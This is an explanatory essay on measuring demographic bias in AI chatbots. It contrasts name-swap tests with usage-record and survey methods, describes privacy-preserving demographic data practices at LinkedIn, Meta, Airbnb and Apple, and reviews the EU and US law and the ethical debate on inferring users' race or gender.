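An auditor runs every prompt twice, once with the name Lakeisha and once with the name Heather. The success rates are identical, so the measured effect of the name is zero. But Black users get useful answers 86% of the time (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 90%), compared with 90% for white users. The 4-percentage-point gap comes entirely from how the chatbot handles dialect.

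The same can happen with anything else that differs between groups. Members of one group may write more often in a language the chatbot handles badly, ask about harder topics, or type shorter prompts because they mostly use a phone. If more of them are on a free plan with a weaker model, the group will get worse answers on average, even to identical prompts. A test that runs both names on the same model won't detect this. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect differences caused by writing style or topic.

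The gap between two groups can be split exactly into two parts:

gap = effect of the name on one group's prompts + difference between the two groups' prompts when the name is the same

A name test measures only the first part, which may be much smaller than the second. Suppose that a typically Black name also lowers the success rate by 1 point whenever the chatbot has access to it. If every Black user had such a name and the chatbot had access to it in 15% of chats, the effect across all chats would be 0.15 points. The total gap would be 4.15 points, and removing the effect of names would still leave 4 points.

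The two parts can also cancel each other out. If a female name lowers the success rate by 2 points but women's prompts are easier and raise it by 2 points, the success rates in usage records will be equal. A name test would then detect unequal treatment that doesn't show up in the records. An audit that claims to cover both unequal treatment and disparate impact therefore needs both usage records and a name test.

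### Changing the dialect or the stated identity

An auditor can find some of what a name test misses by changing other features of the prompt. To test dialect, the auditor writes each request in two dialects, keeping the meaning the same. This is harder than swapping names because rewording a request can change its meaning, as it does when "she be working" becomes "she is working". Fluent speakers of the dialect should write or check the pairs.

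In the example above, a dialect test would show a 10-point difference in success rates. It couldn't show that the gap between Black and white users is 4 points, because the gap depends on what share of their prompts is in the dialect. If Black users wrote only 5% of their prompts that way, the gap would be half a point.

Auditors can also state the user's identity directly. Eloundou and colleagues gave ChatGPT profiles such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." and compared the answers with those for a profile that mentioned only living in Canada. Across 12 tasks, profiles of women produced by far the most harmful stereotypes of the seven identities tested. They found no significant bias for nonbinary users. For users with impaired hearing or vision, the bias was small in most tasks but larger in career advice. For Hindu, Jewish and Muslim users, it was generally small except in stories.

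Stated gender and names had their largest effects in the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.98. It is less clear which had the stronger effect. According to the paper's text, stereotype rates were lower for stated gender than for names, but the axes of its chart imply the opposite. The two rates also aren't directly comparable, because the name test compared women with men and the profile test compared women with users of unstated gender.

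Stated identities can have much larger effects. In the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues described at the start, one biography tripled Claude Opus's refusal rate. That biography combined several traits, so the result alone doesn't show which one mattered.

Some prompts involve another person whose identity also matters. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses stories of personal conflicts and reports a bias in favour of women. One analysis changes only the gender of the narrator's opponent and examines how vulnerable or harmed the opponent seems. An auditor should test all four combinations of genders. If a man asks whether he or his wife was at fault, changing only his gender also makes the couple same-sex, and the chatbot may be reacting to that.

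These tests mainly show how a chatbot reacts when users state their gender, which few real users do. They are weaker evidence of how it treats a woman who asks for help with her tax return without mentioning her gender.

### Whose prompts to count

An auditor running a name test needs information about real users only when combining results from different tasks. Suppose a female name lowers the success rate by 5 points on coding prompts and has no effect on others. Women and men send equal numbers of prompts, but coding makes up 20% of women's prompts and 60% of men's.

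| Prompts used in the test | Share about coding | Average effect of a female name |
|---|---|---|
| All users' prompts | 40% | 2 points |
| Women's prompts | 20% | 1 point |
| Men's prompts | 60% | 3 points |

An auditor who replays a random sample of all prompts will report an effect of 2 points. But women lose only 1 point because of the name on the prompts they actually send. To calculate that figure, the auditor must know which prompts came from women, and the test was supposed to make that information unnecessary.

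Inferring gender from the conversations would bring back that method's errors. If a program labelled every man correctly but mistook half of the women's coding prompts for men's, coding would appear to be only 11% of women's prompts, and the estimated effect on women would fall from 1 point to about 0.6 points.

Other ways of weighting avoid the problem because they measure something else. In their chart of stereotypes by domain, Eloundou and colleagues weighted tasks equally within each domain, and domains equally in the overall average. The legal domain has six tasks and the business domain has ten, so each legal task counted for more in that average, however often people asked for it. *HALF* (2025), which tests eight models on 12 datasets, gives more weight to uses where bias could do more harm. That can help a developer decide what to fix first, but the score doesn't measure how much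 bias a typical woman or man encounters.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that AI providers disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for outside researchers to study how the providers' decisions affect fairness. For the disclosure to be useful in weighting a name test, a developer would need to publish how often each group asks for each kind of task, not just a total for each group. It could measure this reliably only with self-reports from some of its users.

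## Asking users, and what privacy and discrimination law allows

Name tests can't measure the whole gap between real groups of users, and the methods designed to measure it need at least some users to state their gender or race. Other online platforms have published more than chatbot developers about how they get this information. The table compares five of their projects.

| Project | What the company collects or estimates | Who sees it | Published response rate or accuracy |
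|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, fairness of rankings | Voluntary self-reports of race, plus BISG probabilities | One internal team handles race data and another handles outcomes | About 6% of US members answered; no error rates by group |
| Meta, Instagram survey | Voluntary answer to one question about race or ethnicity | A survey firm sees answers but not account names; Meta sees the reverse | None |
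| Meta, housing advertisements | Users' stated sex, plus race estimated by BISG | An outside reviewer sees totals for each advertisement | Share of advertisements that met the targets; no accuracy for race |
| Airbnb, booking success | Race as perceived from a photograph and first name | An outside partner sees photographs and names; Airbnb analyses anonymised records | None |
| Apple, digital identity cards | Age range, sex and apparent skin tone, if the user agrees | Apple gets the data with random noise and no name attached | None |

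### Self-reports at LinkedIn and Meta

LinkedIn asks members to state their race in a voluntary survey. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) explain that the answers were too few and too unrepresentative to use alone, so LinkedIn combines them with BISG probabilities. One team calculates and encrypts the probabilities when a test begins. A product team supplies encrypted outcomes, and the software decrypts only the results for whole groups. LinkedIn then deletes the records about individual members.

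Before each test, LinkedIn also changes about 5% of the survey answers at random, so nobody can be sure that a recorded answer is the member's own. This can distort the totals for small groups. With six categories, a group that gave 1% of the answers would appear to have given about 2%. An analyst can correct the totals, as for mislabelled users, because the rate of random changes is known.

LinkedIn checked BISG against the survey answers and found that adding first names made no meaningful difference. Leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. The check covers only people who answered the survey. Imana and colleagues note that LinkedIn also infers age from graduation dates and gender from first names but doesn't disclose the details.

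Osoba and colleagues report low bias in two ranking systems. For one, they compared recommendation quality across groups and found that the confidence intervals overlapped. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test would find a significant gap. Weighting by BISG probabilities can also make a real gap look smaller.

Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people’s privacy* (2022) describes a one-question survey offered to American Instagram users through a notice at the top of their feed. An outside firm, which Elzayn and colleagues identify as YouGov, collected the answers under random identification numbers. Meta knew which number belonged to each account but not how the user had answered.

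The survey firm splits each answer into pieces and sends them to different universities. For example, it could record "yes" to a racial category as 1 and split it into 58, −91 and 34, which add up to 1 but don't reveal the answer individually. The universities use the pieces to calculate a total for a group without reconstructing anyone's answer. They add random noise before returning the total to Meta, and the survey firm deletes the original answers within 30 days of uploading the pieces.

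A chatbot developer could use the same system to check its labels. The developer would send an encrypted 1 for each respondent its program had labelled white and an encrypted 0 for everyone else. The universities would add up the values for respondents who said they were Black and return the total. The developer would learn how many Black respondents it had mislabelled as white, but not which ones.

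### Perceived race at Airbnb

Airbnb wanted to know whether hosts turned guests away because of how they looked, so it measured perceived race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes how an outside partner judged each guest's race from a photograph and first name.

Even with names removed from the booking records, an employee could identify a guest who was the only one with 11 accepted requests and one rejection. Airbnb therefore makes some records less precise and removes others until several guests share each combination of accepted and rejected requests. It also alters some of the race labels so that guests with identical records don't all have the same label. These steps increase the smallest change that Airbnb can reliably detect by up to 20%, so it may need about 44% more guests to compensate.

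Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that guests perceived as Black successfully booked 91.4% of the time in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. In 2023, the rates were 94.8% and 96.2%. The gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percentage points, which Airbnb describes as "nearly cut in half". The relative gap in failed bookings narrowed less. Guests perceived as Black failed to book 46% more often than guests perceived as white in 2021 and 37% more often in 2023.

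### Estimated race in Meta's advertising system

Meta built its Variance Reduction System (VRS) to settle a 2022 housing discrimination case brought by the US government. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with the people who could have seen it. If women account for 50% of the potential views and 60% of the actual ones, the "variance" is 10%. The system then adjusts Meta's bids to bring the two shares closer.

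Meta proposed Guidehouse as the outside reviewer, and the Justice Department accepted the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024. Among advertisements with more than 1,000 views, 85.5% had a variance of 10% or less for estimated race, above the required 81.0%. For sex, the figure was 95.1%, above the required 91.7%.

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because Meta had supplied the totals. Guidehouse could not check whether BISG had estimated the race of real viewers correctly. Guidehouse found that results on invented data changed with the BISG threshold, and it accepted Meta's 50% threshold as consistent with common practice.

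Meeting the targets also doesn't guarantee that more people see the advertisements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the system reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement also allowed Meta to meet the targets by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had been seeing it more. A chatbot developer could similarly close a gap in refusals by refusing more men, which wouldn't help any women.

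According to the Justice Department, court oversight of the system was due to last until June 27, 2026.

### Noise added on users' devices at Apple

Apple lets people add a state identity card to their phone, and the state decides whether to approve the request. To learn whether approval rates differ between groups, Apple asks some users to share details such as their age range, their sex and the apparent skin tone in their selfie. The phone adds random noise to this information before sending it, and Apple collects it for 90 days unless the user opts out sooner.

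This approach would suit a chatbot app that asks users their gender and records refusals on their phones. It would work less well for people who use the chatbot in a browser or on several devices.

### Who answers the survey

People who volunteer demographic information may differ from those who don't. In a LinkedIn analysis based only on survey answers, 34.6% of white members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. Osoba and colleagues used BISG and the survey to estimate these shares for a random sample of US members, and got 23.3% and 21.9%. The survey overstated the share of members in senior roles by more than 11 points, but the racial gaps were similar (1.2 and 1.4 points). They might be less similar for another outcome.

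Nonresponse can also make a labelling program look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer sends a survey to a random sample of users that includes 1,000 women, half of whom mainly ask about software. The program correctly labels 20% of the women who ask about software and 80% of the others, so its true recall is 50%. If 10% of the women who ask about software answer the survey, compared with 30% of the others, the program will have correctly labelled 130 of the 200 women who answer, and its recall will appear to be 65%.

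If half of all users are women, and the program correctly labels 50% of women but mislabels 10% of men as women, it will label 30% of users as women. Correcting that figure with a recall of 65% instead of 50% puts women's share at 36%.

To reduce the error, the developer can follow up with a random fifth of the people who didn't answer, perhaps offering a small payment. Suppose that, among the women contacted, 36 of the 90 who ask about software now answer, and 42 of the 70 others. Each new answer counts for about ten people who didn't answer the first survey.

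| Survey data | Estimated recall | Corrected share of women |
|---|---|---|
| First survey only | 65% | 36% |
| First survey and follow-up | 55% | 45% |
| If everyone had answered | 50% | 50% |

The follow-up removes about two-thirds of the error in both estimates, so a few answers from reluctant people can improve the estimates more than many from volunteers.

The developer should invite users chosen at random from its list of accounts. If it puts a notice in the app instead, people who use the chatbot every day are more likely to see it than people who use it once a month. With a random sample, the developer also knows the response rate and can compare how often the chatbot refused requests from people who answered and from people who didn't.

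Weighting the answers can also reduce the error. In the example, the developer knows which subjects each user asks about, so it could give more weight to answers from people who ask about software. This would remove the error, because the subject is the only reason the response rates differ. It would work less well if people didn't answer for a reason the developer hadn't recorded, such as distrust of the company. LinkedIn tried a similar correction and dropped it. Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.*, did not think the results could be made reliable enough to guide decisions. Osoba and colleagues add that the corrected estimates got the direction of bias right but not its size.

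### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that offers a chatbot to people in the EU, even if it is based elsewhere. Article 9 bans processing personal data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and certain other traits, unless an exception applies. Gender and age are not on the list, so a developer can estimate gender from account names under the GDPR's ordinary rules. The developer needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on users, and must tell users what it is doing.

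Inferred traits can count as special-category data under Article 9 of the GDPR. In a 2022 case about a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests to be published online, the EU's Court of Justice held that a spouse's name counted as such data because it could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that Article 9's general ban on processing this data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A program that estimates a user's ethnicity from a surname therefore probably falls under Article 9, even when the estimate is wrong. Neither case concerned probabilities that a company calculates only to produce group totals.

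Explicit consent is the most practical exception for a developer. Consent must be freely given, so the developer can't make access to the chatbot depend on answering a question about race. Another exception covers research and statistics, but it requires a basis in EU or national law. The GDPR doesn't apply to totals that are truly anonymous, but it does apply to calculating them from individual users' records.

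### The EU's AI Act and equality rules

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems use special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The rule against sharing could make it hard for providers to use outside partners, as Airbnb and Meta have.

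A general chatbot can become high-risk if a company offers it for a listed purpose, such as screening job applicants, but not merely because people ask it about jobs or loans. Article 10(5) therefore doesn't cover an ordinary audit of a general chatbot.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new article would extend the permission to other AI systems and models, with similar safeguards, and lower the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Developers should check the final text and whether it is in force before relying on the wider permission.

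The AI Act also limits the use of photographs and recordings. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race, religion or certain other traits. The ban has an exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, but a developer that ran a race classifier on its users' selfies or voices would be taking a serious legal risk. The ban does not cover sex or age.

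EU countries must also prohibit indirect discrimination by race and sex in services offered to the public. Indirect discrimination is close to what American law calls disparate impact. These rules probably cover chatbots, so a developer in Europe may be liable for a racial gap that it can't easily measure without users' consent.

### American law

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its credit discrimination rules. In December, the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for recipients of federal funding.

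An executive order can't repeal a law passed by Congress. Congress wrote the disparate-impact test into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it for housing in 2015. Workers and tenants can still sue on that basis. These laws cover particular decisions, so they may apply if an employer uses a chatbot to rank applicants, but they generally don't cover someone asking ChatGPT for a recipe or help with homework.

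Regulation B, a federal credit rule, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. But lenders must collect this information for many home loans, which is why researchers could test their methods on mortgage records. The rule would affect a bank that used a chatbot to take loan applications, but not a general chatbot developer surveying its users.

State discrimination laws still apply. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on workers, and California has similar rules. New Jersey's disparate-impact rules also cover businesses open to the public, though whether this includes a chatbot is unsettled. California's main law on discrimination by businesses usually requires proof of intent.

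State privacy laws are more likely to affect a chatbot audit. Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut generally require consent before a company processes data revealing someone's race or ethnicity, and Colorado's rules explicitly cover inferences. California instead lets users limit how companies use such data.

LinkedIn left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws, and this may have affected its results. In one test, recommendation quality for every racial group was less than 80% of the figure for the full test population. Osoba and colleagues think this most likely happened because the people left out, who also included members outside the US, differed from those who remained.

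Developers must also keep their promises to users, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. A company could break that law by telling users, as OpenAI does, that it doesn't infer their sensitive traits, and then estimating their race for an audit.

| Law | Does it reach ordinary use of a general chatbot? |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, for users in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 10(5) | No, unless the developer offers the chatbot for a high-risk purpose |
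| AI Act, ban on biometric sorting | Yes, if the developer infers race from faces or voices |
| EU rules on indirect discrimination | Probably |
| US employment, housing and credit discrimination laws | Generally no |
| State privacy laws | Yes, in many states |
| State discrimination laws | Depends on the state |

### The dispute over inference and consent

Critics object that inference assigns people identities they haven't chosen, as when a program with only two gender labels misgenders nonbinary users. Deleting the labels afterwards prevents staff from misusing them, but nonbinary users are still missing from the audit's results.

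Inference can also create sensitive profiles. In *Eyes Off My Data*, Villeneuve, Park and McCullough report on two expert meetings held by the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The experts said that protecting privacy doesn't by itself remove the risks of collecting demographic data. The report lists other harms, such as putting people in the wrong category or using their data in ways they didn't expect. For instance, a company might collect race data for an audit and later use it for advertising.

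The objection about consent is the hardest to answer. LinkedIn can estimate the race of people who never answered its survey. Some may not have seen the survey, and others may have deliberately kept their race private. LinkedIn lets members opt out of its measurements, but this gives little protection to people who don't know that the measurements exist.

Defenders reply that refusing to measure race doesn't stop discrimination. Villeneuve and colleagues write that refusing can hide the harm, and that marginalised communities have argued for collecting such data. Companies may also prefer not to know, since a company that finds discrimination and does nothing could face legal trouble. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights called Meta's survey "promising" in *Meta’s Racial Identification Data Survey Holds Promise* (2022), provided that the survey had proper safeguards and Meta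 let independent groups examine its work.

Both sides have a strong case, and which is stronger depends on the alternatives to inference. If a developer can get enough answers by asking users, it has little reason to infer everyone's race. Inference is easier to defend when the suspected harm is serious and a survey would reach too few members of a small group. Even then, the developer should leave out anyone who has explicitly declined to answer and report how many people that excludes.

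### Producing only group totals

A middle position would allow inference but limit the developer to group totals. Fabris, Esuli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Fairness under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes via Quantification*, argue that quantification, the method described earlier for estimating group shares, can separate estimates about groups from inferences about individuals.

This is an improvement over a permanent list of users and their supposed races. But the software usually still calculates a score for each person before combining the scores, and a developer could save them. Keeping the promise therefore requires controls on the calculation as well as on the published results.

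Totals can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose an analyst asks for the estimated number of Black users in a group of 1,000 and gets 130.0. The analyst removes one person, repeats the request and gets 129.4. The difference of 0.6 means the program gave that person a 60% probability of being Black. A minimum group size would not prevent this, because both groups are large.

Random noise can hide the difference. If each total typically shifts by about 10, a change of 0.6 reveals very little. But noise makes small audits less precise. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, adding that much noise to each refusal count would typically shift the measured gap in refusal rates by about 1.4 percentage points, which could hide a true gap of 2 points. With 100,000 people in each group, the shift would be only about 0.014 points.

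Group totals can still affect how a company treats individuals. The part of Meta's system that adjusts bids uses the latest group totals and a numerical summary of the person who might see the advertisement, but it doesn't receive any individual's race or gender. Meta can therefore change someone's chance of seeing the advertisement without assigning them a race in that step. A chatbot developer that adjusted its model in this way would need to check whether the change made answers worse for anyone.

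Producing only totals therefore needs further safeguards to be defensible. The developer should tell users about the audit and let them opt out easily. It should keep demographic data separate from account names, delete individual scores after each test, and bar staff from using them for advertising or to personalise answers. It also needs to add noise to the totals and limit repeated requests about nearly identical groups.

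An outside reviewer should be able to test the labels against self-reports, using a system like Meta's survey if necessary. Guidehouse had only Meta's totals, so it could not have detected a BISG error that was the same for every advertisement.
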